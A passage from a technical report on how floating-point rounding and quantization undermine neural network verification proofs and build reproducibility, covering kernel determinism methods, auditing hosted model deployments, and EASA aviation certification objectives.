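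The fastest method is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose the margin is 2x − y + 1, where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest possible margin is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 + 1 = 1.5, so no allowed input can change the class. In a real network, the verifier repeats this layer by layer, and the ranges become wider than necessary, so the verifier may fail to prove a true claim. Complete verifiers search for an exact answer and return either a proof or a counterexample, but take much longer.

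A sound verifier proves only true statements. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output the network would give in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce with its number format, rounding and order of addition.

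### A bound that misses the program's answer

Many verifiers already guard against rounding in their own calculations by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This gives theoretical soundness but not practical soundness, as a sum of three numbers shows. The 64-bit format, with 53 significant bits, can hold only even numbers just above 2⁵³, as BF16 can just above 256:

(2⁵³ + 1) + 1 → 2⁵³ + 1 → 2⁵³

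2⁵³ + (1 + 1) → 2⁵³ + 2

Suppose the verifier adds in the second order. Every step is exact, so its lower and upper bounds are both 2⁵³ + 2, the true sum. A program that adds in the first order returns 2⁵³, outside those bounds. If the verifier had used the first order, rounding down would have given a lower bound of 2⁵³ and rounding up an upper bound of 2⁵³ + 4, and this range contains both results.

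Szász and colleagues prove that such bounds always cover a program that adds in the same order as the verifier, but may not cover one that adds in a different order. On real chips, the order can change with the kernel and the batch size. The researchers extend the result to more refined verifiers that pass formulas from layer to layer. Some of these add an allowance for rounding at every step, but their bounds still fail for a sum of 2⁵³ and nine 1s.

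To test eight existing tools, they built networks whose behaviour depends on the environment in which the networks run. The tools were MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. They ran β-CROWN in three set-ups, for a total of ten configurations. A configuration passed if it certified none of 100 images of handwritten digits.

| What the network's behaviour depended on | Configurations that passed, of 10 |
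|---|---|
| Number format | 0 |
| Order of addition, easiest test | 10 |
| Order of addition, harder test | 4 |
| Order of addition, hardest test | 0 |

The number-format failures are serious, because one of these networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Each verifier ran in the format where the network behaved correctly, so running it in the format the program runs in might have exposed the problem.

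The hardest test is weaker evidence about real deployments because the network's bad behaviour appeared in none of the eight environments the researchers tried, which combined two software libraries, CPU or GPU, and two batch sizes. They argue that a verifier should detect it anyway, since engineers can rarely list every order in which a complex system might perform its operations.

### Why practical soundness costs more

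Ten numbers can be added in 34,459,425 ways, even if a + b and b + a count as the same, and a layer may add thousands. For a lower bound, a verifier only has to follow the order that gives the smallest result, but no simple rule finds that order. Adding the largest numbers first doesn't always work, even though it may make the small ones disappear in rounding. With 2⁵³ and three copies of 1.25, it gives 2⁵³ + 6 because each 1.25 rounds up to 2, while adding the small numbers first gives 2⁵³ + 4.

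Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the smallest result is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for every large case. Other researchers have proved that a similar problem, finding the order with the smallest worst-case error, is NP-hard.

If the program always adds in one known order, the verifier can follow that order and doesn't need the search. The proof then applies only to inference targets that use the same order, number format and rounding rule. For tensor cores, the verifier would also have to model how they add several products at once and cut off bits.

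### Proofs refuted on ordinary networks

A verifier can also produce a false proof for an ordinarily trained network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained two image classifiers and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They darkened a test image until it only just passed MIPVerify's robustness check. They then made tiny random changes to a second image at the edge of the supposedly safe region, looking for a version that the running program would classify differently.

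They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch. The program's output contradicted the proof in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd method, which rounds at different points from the others, accounted for 32 of these, and matrix multiplication on the GPU accounted for 8. So a proof can fail with one kernel even when the same search finds no counterexample with another.

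The adjusted images were as close as possible to the limit of what MIPVerify would certify, so the rate does not apply to ordinary images. CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the adjusted ones. Its looser bounds prevented false certifications here, although Jia and Rinard could make it produce one with a network designed for the purpose.

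Jia and Rinard argue that no fixed allowance for rounding error is safe for all networks, because the size of the error depends on the network. They therefore reject the workaround of proving robustness for changes up to 0.1 and claiming it only up to 0.09999.

### Certificates that allow for rounding

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) adds an allowance calculated for each network and input. The method starts from a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L × d. In exact arithmetic, an input is robust to changes up to size ε if its margin is greater than L × ε. With a margin of 3.0, L = 8 and ε = 0.3, the check passes because 8 × 0.3 is 2.4.

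A program that rounds has no such constant, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps L for the exact network and requires

m − L × ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

Here m is the margin the program computed, E₁ bounds the effect of rounding at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at every other input in the region. If E₁ is 0.20 and E₂ is 0.25, the margin of 3.0 still passes, with 0.15 to spare. A margin of 2.8 would pass the old check but fail the new one.

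To find E₁ and E₂, the method works through the network layer by layer, multiplying the error so far by the most that each layer could enlarge it and then adding the layer's own rounding error. The bound for each sum holds for every order of addition, so the method avoids the search that Szász and colleagues describe. In the example with 2⁵³, two additions with a relative error of at most 2⁻⁵³ each can shift the total by about 2. The bound therefore runs from about 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 and covers both orders. Because the bound must be loose enough for every order, the method may reject inputs that are in fact robust.

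The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The network consists of fully connected layers, with activation functions such as ReLU that do not round.
- The program rounds every operation separately to the nearest value and keeps very small numbers instead of replacing them with zero.
- No value overflows, which the method checks for each layer.

Murray ran the networks in a simple NumPy program because TensorFlow breaks the second assumption by replacing very small numbers with zero. An extension covers that case, but the computer-checked proofs do not include it. The theory does not cover fused operators, chip-specific kernels or low-precision accelerators, so it does not apply to a build that uses TF32 on tensor cores, even if the weights are stored in FP32. A proof checker confirmed the theorems, but not the Python program that issues the certificates.

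The table gives the share of test inputs certified for six networks. For the last column, Murray also ran each input in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and used the measurements to tighten the error bounds.

| Test set | Exact arithmetic assumed | FP32 rounding allowed for | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
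| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST ByClass (characters) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST Balanced (characters) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 arises because its inputs are much larger relative to the change being certified, and larger values produce larger rounding errors. Network size does not explain it, since the EMNIST ByClass network has the same architecture and lost only 1.2 points. Certification took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-off calculation that took between 5 seconds and about 3 minutes per network.

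Murray compared this with ERAN, the only other public verifier known to allow for rounding in networks of this size. On CIFAR-10, the share of inputs that ERAN both certified and classified correctly fell from 41.26% to 3.00% when it allowed for FP32 rounding, even in a configuration that undercounted the rounding. With 64-bit measurements, the share for Murray's method fell from 35.95% to 27.52%. The two tools certify regions of different shapes, so the drops are more comparable than the percentages themselves.

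In FP16, neither tool certified anything. Murray's error bound becomes useless once a layer has 2,048 inputs, and the first CIFAR-10 layer has 3,072. Kernels that add 16-bit products in FP32 should have smaller errors, but Murray leaves that case to future work.

How much the allowance matters in practice depends on where the weights come from. For three normally trained FP32 networks, Murray searched for ordinary images that would refute a certificate based on exact arithmetic and found none at the usual values of ε. When Murray changed the weights to magnify rounding errors, Murray refuted 24, 204 and 370 certificates, although each network lost less than two points of accuracy. A buyer who cannot trust the supplier of the weights therefore has more reason to demand the stricter check.

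Another approach is to verify the program's code directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives an example of what this could detect. The activation function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic, but its FP32 version sometimes does. According to Murray, the networks in that paper's benchmark have at most 170,000 parameters, and existing tools solve few of the benchmark's problems.

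### Proofs about quantized networks

Integer sums do not depend on the order of addition, so a verifier can describe an integer network bit for bit. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) introduced the first complete verifier for networks quantized to more than one bit. The verifier translates each multiplication, addition and shift into a logical formula, and a solver searches for an input that violates the property being checked.

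They tested a digit classifier with 890 neurons in versions from 6 to 10 bits. They regrouped the long sums into balanced trees, which did not change the results because the addition was exact. The solver then found every attack within 16 hours, with a median of 3 hours and 41 minutes. Without regrouping, it ran out of time on every problem above 6 bits.

*QVIP* (2022) later reported a method about 100 times faster than the best earlier verifier, on networks of similar size. But *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that the general problem of verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. Computer scientists believe that such problems are harder than verifying a ReLU network in exact arithmetic, which is NP-complete, so quantization does not necessarily make a network easier to verify, even though it makes the arithmetic easier to describe.

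Jia and Rinard suggest a way to get exact sums from floating-point hardware. If all inputs to a layer are multiples of 1/16 and all weights are multiples of 1/64, every correct sum is a multiple of 1/1,024. As long as the hardware's error is less than half of that, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum.

### From one bit width to another

A proof for one bit width does not automatically hold for another, even one with more bits. For example, a network's answer might depend on whether a value of 5/16, or 0.3125, is above 0.3.

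| Bits after the binary point | 5/16 rounds to | Above 0.3? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Yes |
| 2 | 1/4 | No |
| 3 | 3/8 | Yes |

Giacobbe and colleagues built a small network that is robust on one input with one or three such bits but not with two, and on another input only with two. A verifier that assumed exact arithmetic missed some attacks on the quantized versions of the digit classifier and reported others that did not work. These errors became more frequent as the number of bits fell.

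However, *QVIP* found that networks trained with simulated quantization became much more robust as the number of bits increased, while their accuracy stayed similar. Other properties can also change with the number of bits. For a network that predicts students' maths grades, Giacobbe and colleagues calculated the largest possible gap between the predicted grades of two students who differ only in gender, and this gap grew as the number of bits fell.

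A proof about the original network can also apply to the quantized network if a second proof limits how much quantization changes the outputs. *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression* (2023) and *QEBVerif* (2022) both calculate limits that hold throughout a region of inputs. Suppose one proof shows that the original network's margin is at least 0.5 everywhere in that region, and another shows that quantization moves no score by more than 0.2. The margin can then shrink by at most 0.4, so the quantized network gives the same answer as the original for every input in the region.

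The second proof has to include every rounding step in the build. The definition in *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression* covers rounding weights and biases, but an INT8 build also rounds the values passed between layers. Murray notes that methods for comparing a network with its quantized version often assume exact arithmetic for both.

Even a bit-for-bit proof depends on the rounding rule it uses. Giacobbe and colleagues define requantization as cutting off the fractional part, which turns −12.5 into −12, but their formula uses a right shift, which gives −13. A proof based on that formula covers a kernel that shifts but not one that rounds to the nearest integer, even if both run the same INT8 file.

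## Making builds agree and testing whether they do

Test results and proofs carry over from one build to another if both perform exactly the same arithmetic. Engineers can arrange this by fixing the choices that usually vary between chips, or they can let the arithmetic vary and test whether the outputs still match. The methods described below for fixing the arithmetic cover only some of a model's operations, so a team that uses one still has to test.

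### LayerCast and the limits of higher precision

Yuan and colleagues designed LayerCast to get most of the stability of FP32 with less memory. It loads the weights in FP32, then converts those of the linear layers (the layers that multiply by a weight matrix) to BF16 for storage. It converts each matrix back to FP32 just before using it, so all the arithmetic runs in FP32. On MATH500, fewer than 3.4% of one reasoning model's answers differed between configurations, compared with over 90% in BF16. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32.

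LayerCast shrinks rounding differences but does not remove them, because the vendor's library still chooses the order of addition. Cooper and colleagues explain why more precision alone cannot eliminate flips. In the models they tested, about 1% of tokens had a margin below 0.1, and about one in 10,000 had a margin below 0.001. The share of tokens with a margin below a small value x was therefore roughly ρ × x, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17 depending on the model. If a change of GPU shifts the margin by Δ, the chance that a token flips is about

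½ × ρ × Δ.

The half is there because a shift that widens the margin cannot change the answer.

If ρ = 0.1, the median shift in BF16, 0.063, gives a flip chance of about 0.3% per token, or a 96% chance of at least one flip over 1,000 tokens. With LayerCast, the median shift between an A100 and an L40S was about 0.00002, which gives one flip per million tokens, or a 0.1% chance over 1,000 tokens. Making the arithmetic ten times more precise reduces flips about tenfold but does not eliminate them. A fuller version of this calculation typically predicted about 1.5 times the divergence that Cooper and colleagues measured.

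LayerCast is also slow. It stores the weights in BF16, but at every step the GPU writes out an FP32 copy of each matrix and reads it back. Reading the weights already takes much of the time when a model generates text for only a few users at once.

### ReproFuse

Cooper and colleagues instead propose ReproFuse, which replaces the library's kernels for the linear layers. Its kernels read the weights in BF16 and convert them inside the chip, so no FP32 copy goes through memory. They also follow four rules that make the order of addition depend only on the matrices' dimensions.

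| Rule | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Use the ordinary FP32 cores, never the tensor cores | 2.4 times slower than TF32 for small batches, 5.6 times for long prompts |
| Fix the kernel settings for each range of matrix shapes, with no timing search | 1.4% slower than the best settings at the median, 22% at worst |
| Choose the number of segments from the length of the sum alone, and add the partial sums in a fixed order | None (4% faster than adding them as they arrive) |
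| Keep the same settings for every batch from 1 to 64 requests | Retuning for each batch size would be 5% to 25% faster for up to 16 requests on an A100 or H100 |

The first rule works because an ordinary core's multiply-add has a specified result on every chip. Greater accuracy doesn't ensure identical results, since a three-pass version of TF32 was more accurate than plain FP32 in the tests but never gave the same bits on all three GPUs. The second rule also helps enforce the first, because a timing search that could change the arithmetic selected TF32 in 26 of 27 cases.

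These kernels gave identical bits on the A100, L40S and H100 in all seven matrix tests described earlier. Cooper and colleagues then ran three language models on four benchmarks, for a total of 12 tests. In BF16, at least two of the GPUs produced different text for 31% to 100% of the problems, depending on the test.

| Measure | LayerCast | ReproFuse |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in which any text differed between GPUs | 5 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
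| Largest share of problems affected in a test | 0.51% | 0.08% |
| Token positions with bit-identical margins, A100 and L40S | 4.0% | 98.4% |
| Token positions with bit-identical margins, H100 and another GPU | 2.3% | 9.6% |

In the first two rows, the methods differ only slightly in absolute terms. Across all 12 tests, about nine problems in 6,100 differed with LayerCast and one with ReproFuse.

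The last row is low because ReproFuse covers only the linear layers. Attention, normalisation, position encoding and token selection still use the serving program's own kernels, some of which differ on the H100. The researchers traced the one remaining flip to the first attention layer, where the H100's output differed by about 0.00000006. The difference grew through later layers until two tokens tied exactly on the H100, while the other GPUs had a margin of 0.0000038 between them. The final answer to the problem was the same on all three GPUs.

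With up to 64 requests, ReproFuse guarantees that an answer doesn't depend on the server's load. With 65, the kernels switch to their settings for long prompts and the bits change. ReproFuse probably would not remove the differences described earlier that come from cached prefixes, because generating text and reading a prompt can also use different settings. Every test ran on a single NVIDIA GPU, so the results do not cover other vendors' chips or models split across several GPUs.

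ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 1.43 times as fast as LayerCast on the A100 and H100, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as fast on the L40S. Both methods multiply matrices without tensor cores, so they lose the main source of speed in ordinary BF16 inference. A team that switches to either method creates a new build, and its earlier BF16 test results do not automatically apply to that build.

Fixing the order of addition may come to slow kernels less. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes a change to the Triton compiler that fixes the order by adding terms in a balanced tree. On two recent NVIDIA GPUs, 19 of 27 kernels ran within 10% of their speed without a fixed order, and five ran faster.

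### The cost of power-of-two scales

In INT8 models, the order of the long sums doesn't affect the result. Kernels can still disagree when they apply the scales in different orders, and power-of-two scales remove this remaining disagreement. But Chen's first models with such scales were unusable because their perplexity rose by 157%.

The first models were wrong because they used the new scales but kept the old integers. Suppose a group of weights has a scale of 0.01, so that a weight of 1.2 is stored as 120. The nearest power of two is 1/128, or about 0.0078. With that scale, 120 stands for 0.94, and every weight in the group shrinks by 22%. Chen corrected this by quantizing the original weights again with the new scales. In the example, 1.2 would then need the integer 154, which the converter clips to 127, but most smaller weights keep nearly their original values.

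| Model | Change in perplexity | Does the 90% interval include zero? | Texts identical with both kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | +0.32% | Yes | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.28% | Yes | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen3 14B | +0.48% | No | 8 of 8 |

With the original scales, none of the eight texts matched for any model. Rounding each scale up to the next power of two avoids clipping but makes the steps coarser, and it degraded the smallest model more (0.54%).

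These increases in perplexity are small, but perplexity is a narrow measure. The refusal audits in the section on quantized language models found large changes in behaviour where text quality was almost the same, so a requantized model needs its own safety tests. The evidence also comes from only one pair of kernels on one type of GPU. Chen searched ten serving programs for a second suitable pair and found none.

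### Comparing bits

The strictest test is to run two builds on the same inputs and compare every bit of the results. Cankaya suggests hashing one set of values from the last layer at the last token of a long text, instead of storing all the intermediate values, since almost any earlier numerical difference would change those values.

The person checking doesn't need the same GPU either. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA GPUs (the A100, L40, L40S and H100), and tested it on Qwen3 4B. Its results for the model's feed-forward layers matched all four GPUs in every bit. For an attention layer reading 4,000 tokens, all 71 million values matched. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most of the leading models.

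Emulation is slow, but an auditor can check a random sample of records. If an operator misreports 0.1% of its records and the auditor recomputes 3,200, the auditor has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya's estimates imply that checking 3,200 records a day would occupy at least 30 server processors for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token.

A match shows only that the two runs gave the same numerical results on the inputs tested. Both results may be wrong, because the builds may contain the same fault, and the builds may still disagree on other inputs. For single kernels, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* presents programs that determine from the compiled code whether two kernels give the same bits on every input. A timing search can use these programs to consider only kernels that agree, which would relax ReproFuse's second rule.

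A mismatch is harder to interpret, since every bit pattern can change while every decision stays the same, as with the small FP32 classifier in the first section. Different inputs can also cause a mismatch. Llama 3.2's chat template inserts the current date into the prompt, and when Cooper and colleagues' runs extended over two days, this alone produced different text on different GPUs for up to 37.6% of problems. They fixed the date for all their reported results. An engineer should therefore compare input tokens before outputs.

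### Comparing values within a tolerance

The outputs of correct kernels often differ in their last bits, so engineers usually count two values as matching if they are close enough. Chen tested how well this works by adding known faults to an INT8 kernel and running seven checks. The inputs came from all 196 INT8 layers of Qwen3 1.7B. The check on output values allowed a difference of one BF16 step, the smallest tolerance that still accepts legitimate rounding differences.

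Five of the faults affected the last part of the calculation, where the kernel applies the scales and rounds. With the model's own scales, none of the checks detected any of them, even when the fault applied to every output. The faults never moved an output by more than one BF16 step, and two correct kernels can also differ by one step, so no tolerance can separate the faults from differences between correct kernels. Near 1, for example, BF16 can store 1 and 1.0078 but nothing between them. A correct kernel rounds 1.006 up to 1.0078, while a faulty kernel that cuts off the extra digits stores 1. Two correct kernels can also store different values if tiny differences in their FP32 results put them on opposite sides of the halfway point.

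Larger errors are easier to find. When Chen gave the two kernels different inputs, the outputs moved by 68 to 35,571 steps in about two thirds of the cases.

Power-of-two scales let an engineer require exact equality instead. In that test, the equality check caught the cut-off fault in all 494 cases where that fault changed an output. The other four faults did not change any output with these scales. One of the four was multiplying the two scales together first. A correct kernel may also do this, so whether it is a fault depends on the specification.

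Chen's result applies to a limit on the size of each difference. A test could also count how many outputs differ. In Chen's earlier experiment, two correct kernels disagreed on about five outputs per million, while a kernel that cuts off digits everywhere would change about half of all outputs. None of the seven checks counted differing outputs. A count would not help with a fault that affects only a few outputs.

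Passing a tolerance test therefore rules out large errors on the tested inputs, but not small systematic faults or changes to decisions with small margins.

### Comparing decisions on chosen inputs

A team that cares about a model's answers can compare them directly, using margins to choose the inputs. For each model, Rane took 2,000 training inputs and selected as probes the 200 on which the original had the smallest margins. Rane did this before converting anything, so the choice could not depend on the results. The rule was to flag a build if its answer to any probe changed.

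Rane counted a build as one the rule should catch if it changed at least 0.5% of decisions on the full test set.

| Result | 200 low-margin inputs | 200 random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Image builds caught | 40 of 40 | 95% |
| Text builds caught | 6 of 6 | 67% |
| Rank correlation with the full flip rate, image builds | 0.988 | 0.958 |
| Rank correlation with the full flip rate, text builds | 0.999 | 0.838 |

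The low-margin set also raised no false alarms on the 35 FP32 conversions that changed no decisions. With so few text builds, the two rates in the second row could differ by chance.

Random inputs catch the faulty builds fairly well because most of those builds change many decisions. If a build changes, or flips, the decision on a share f of all inputs, the chance that 200 random inputs contain no flip is (1 − f)²⁰⁰. This is under 1% for a flip rate of 2.4%, but 37% for a rate of 0.5%. Low-margin inputs help most when the rate is low. One LiteRT build of ResNet 50 flipped 51 of the 200 low-margin inputs but only 10 of 200 random ones. If flips were five times as common among low-margin inputs for a build with a rate of 0.5%, testing 200 of them instead of 200 random inputs would cut the chance of missing the fault from 37% to about 0.6%.

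The absence of false alarms is weak evidence for the rule, since a build that changes no decisions on 7,854 images is unlikely to change any on 200 more. Rane also counts the TF32 and FP16 image builds, which changed only a few decisions, as neither catches nor false alarms. The rule would flag every INT8 image build in the main comparison, including the four that kept their accuracy. A team that wants to ship an INT8 build therefore needs a limit on how many probes may flip, and the high rank correlations suggest that the number of flips is a useful measure.

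When no probe flips, the build has preserved the decisions that small numerical changes are most likely to disturb. The probes may miss faults that don't depend on the margin, such as the Mac padding error that appeared only above a certain array size. They also don't test confidence scores or long generated text.

### Comparing output statistics

Tests of a hosted language model often have to rely on its text alone. If the provider samples tokens at random, two correct runs will differ unless they use the same random numbers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on sharing those numbers. Many serving programs sample by adding a random number to each token's logit and choosing the token with the highest total, so a verifier with the same model and random seed can repeat the choice.

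Suppose the verifier's logits for two tokens are 5.0 and 4.8, and the shared random numbers are 0.1 and 0.6. The totals are 5.1 and 5.4, so the provider should have chosen the second token. If the provider reports the first, the test records a gap of 0.3. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from systems it considers correct.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between correct systems. The test distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the BF16 original almost perfectly within 300 tokens (AUROC above 0.999). Detecting an 8-bit KV cache usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because most of the tokens generated with it were the same as the original's.

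The result depends on which systems the verifier accepts as correct. For one mixture-of-experts model, after allowing for the normal differences between A100 and H200 GPUs, the simple average could no longer detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Giving more weight to rare large gaps made the change detectable again. The Hugging Face version of that model differed from vLLM about as much as a version with an 8-bit cache did. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face version out of the accepted group, but another verifier could reasonably have included it, which would have made small faults harder to find.

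Looser tests, which do not need a shared seed, compare only the overall distribution of answers or the average probability that the reference model gives to the provider's tokens. A provider can easily cheat the second kind. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit model until this average matched the original model's, that kind of test did little better than guessing, though their own test still worked.

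Passing any of these tests shows that the provider's output is statistically close to the accepted systems' output on the sampled prompts. Individual answers can still change, and detecting rare faults may take far more tokens.

### Identifying the hardware and serving software

The same small differences can reveal which hardware and software are running behind an interface. An outside evaluator runs a known model on many combinations of the two, records the answers, and trains a classifier to recognise each combination. Wimbauer and colleagues did this with yes/no questions, searches for a rare word or a number in a longer text, and requests to repeat a sentence 100 times. Each kind of prompt exercises a different part of the serving program.

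Greedy decoding allowed the perfect identification described earlier, but random sampling hides part of the signal, even with 50 answers per prompt. The table gives the average accuracy for three models.

| Component | Guessing | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving program | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% |
| Attention software | 17% | 100% | 71% | 46% |
| GPU type | 33% | 100% | 78% | 58% |

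The classifier has to be trained under conditions similar to those in which it will be used. When the temperature differed between training and use, its accuracy at identifying GPU types fell to between 34% and 42%, close to guessing. A change in batch size did less harm under greedy decoding, where accuracy was 68% to 97%, depending on the model.

An interface that also returns token probabilities reveals more. Zhang and colleagues distinguished 18 combinations of GPU, number format and attention software with 83.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 5.6%. They identified every BF16 combination perfectly, and every error involved FP16. In a test with SGLang on rented cloud GPUs, accuracy was 99.1% over 16 combinations. These results require a known model. On unfamiliar language models, the classifier recognised the number format with 22.7% to 60.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%.

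An evaluator can use this to check whether a provider runs a model on the promised GPU, or whether the public service still uses the inference target that the evaluator tested. A match is only evidence that the system resembles one of the reference systems. A classifier trained on three GPU types will assign a fourth to one of those three, and a dishonest provider could send suspected test prompts to the promised hardware. The method also cannot distinguish two GPUs that give identical outputs. This is a problem for an evaluator who wants to know where or on what equipment the model runs, but not for one who wants to know whether test results still hold.

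Making builds agree therefore removes information that auditors could use. Cankaya notes that if a provider adopts batch-invariant kernels, nobody can infer the batch size from the outputs, and unreported requests become harder to detect. Cankaya suggests that a monitoring agreement could require kernels whose results vary with the properties an inspector needs to check.

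## Qualifying the inference target in aircraft and cars

In conventional avionics, developers have to verify requirements on the computer that will fly in the aircraft, or justify why results from another environment also hold on that computer. Valot and colleagues, who work at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, ask how a neural network can satisfy this rule.

Valot and colleagues describe two extreme approaches. A team can repeat on the target every check it made on the reference model, including those with sensor noise and unusual inputs. Or it can make the target reproduce the reference model's predictions exactly, so that the earlier results apply without repeating the checks. To do that, the team has to work out and rebuild every operation inside the training framework, and the result is valid for only one version of a framework that changes regularly. They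 report that earlier work that considered exact replication found it costly.

Their own method falls between these two. It lets the outputs differ by a small amount, which the team calculates so that every performance requirement still holds.

### EASA's objectives for the step to the target

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, gives the fullest public account of what a regulator may expect in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper whose second issue dates from March 2024. Level 1 covers AI that assists a person, and Level 2 covers AI that works together with one. The concept paper sets numbered objectives for the applicant, the company that seeks approval. These objectives bear most directly on the step from the trained model to the aircraft:

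| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| LM-06 | Document any optimisation after training that may change the model's behaviour, such as quantization, and assess its effect |
| IMP-01 | Write requirements for the implementation, including the tolerances for comparing its outputs with the trained model's |
| IMP-04 | Identify every conversion and optimisation, check its effect, and record the tools and hardware it needs |
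| IMP-06 | Verify that none of these steps has harmed the properties the model must keep |
| IMP-07 | Identify the differences between the training platform and the platform used to verify the converted model, and assess their effect |
| IMP-08 | Run the test data set on the converted model and explain any difference in the results |
| IMP-09 and IMP-10 | Verify its stability under small disturbances and its robustness in adverse conditions |
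| IMP-11 | Test it against its requirements on the target, first as a component and then connected to its sensors and neighbouring systems |

IMP-07 adapts the conventional avionics rule. Applicants must analyse the differences between platforms unless they verify all the model's properties on the target platform. EASA mentions mathematical libraries and machine-learning frameworks as likely sources of difference.

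Under the concept paper, if an optimisation such as quantization changes the model's behaviour or performance, the applicant has to move that optimisation back to the training stage and include it in the tests there. For example, an INT8 version that changes 4% of decisions would become the reference model, and the team would collect its evidence on that version. If an optimisation has no effect beyond the agreed tolerances, the applicant can apply it during implementation.

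EASA lists two optimisations that may be acceptable during implementation: a change of arithmetic, for example to a fixed-point format, and the Winograd method for convolutions. Both can alter the model's outputs, because a fixed-point format with few bits is a form of quantization and the Winograd method changes where the program rounds. Whether a particular change is acceptable therefore depends on the tolerance, but the concept paper gives no value for it and no method of deriving one. EASA expects that applicants will need specific verification methods, such as formal proofs, to show that the model has kept its properties.

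Records are another weak point. EASA's list of items for configuration management includes the training, validation and test data and the tools that transformed the data, but not the calibration inputs used for quantization. Rane found that changing only those inputs changes some of a build's decisions, so an applicant who wants to be able to rebuild the certified version should keep them too. IMP-04 arguably covers them already, since it calls for the assumptions behind each transformation.

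The choice of chip affects how much existing guidance the applicant can use. EASA considers its current hardware guidance to cover FPGAs (programmable chips), custom chips and ordinary commercial processors. It does not cover GPUs and other AI accelerators, where processes can interfere with one another in complex ways and the order of work may vary between runs. EASA writes that GPUs will need their own guidance.

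### Moving an approved model to another chip

The concept paper also covers running an already approved model on a new inference platform. A table marks the objectives for which evidence from the earlier project can still count, and compares this case with a move to a newer version of the training framework.

| Group of objectives | New inference platform | New training framework version |
|---|---|---|
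| Collecting, labelling and preparing data | Earlier evidence counts | Earlier evidence counts |
| Training the model and testing the result (LM-01 to LM-15) | Earlier evidence counts | Objectives apply again |
| Converting the model and testing it on the target (IMP-01 to IMP-11) | Objectives apply again | Objectives apply again |
| Monitoring confidence and performance in service (EXP-04 to EXP-09) | Objectives apply again | Objectives apply again |

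A few objectives that check the completeness of other checks always apply.

This division fits the experiments in the earlier sections, because a new chip doesn't change what the network learned but can change any of the arithmetic after that. Repeating the monitoring objectives also makes sense. They require a system to report its confidence and check that this confidence stays within set limits. In the drone tests by Michelson and colleagues, changing the machine shifted some probabilities enough to move a confidence score across such a limit.

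The division works less well when the new chip requires a new quantization. EASA expects no change to LM-06, the objective on quantization, when only the platform changes. But Shin found that some accelerators work only with their vendor's own quantization. An applicant who moves to one of these has a new optimisation that may change the model's behaviour, and under EASA's own rule that optimisation belongs back in the training stage.

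Buyers of a finished model also have qualification work to do. EASA distinguishes models that the buyer must convert from models that arrive as a library already verified on a target platform. Buyers of such a library can skip the objectives on conversion and several on testing the trained model. They still have to meet IMP-06 to IMP-11, which include objectives on the test data, robustness checks and tests of the integrated system.

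None of this is binding yet. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June and accepted comments until August 12. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which may operate without a person present. An EASA (2026) paper for a September conference of aviation authorities still described the issue as proposed.

The regulation is also unfinished. In a separate proposal, NPA 2025-07, EASA responds to the European Union's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded to them by September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

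### ED-324, still a draft

Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, has been working on an industry standard for showing compliance. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983.

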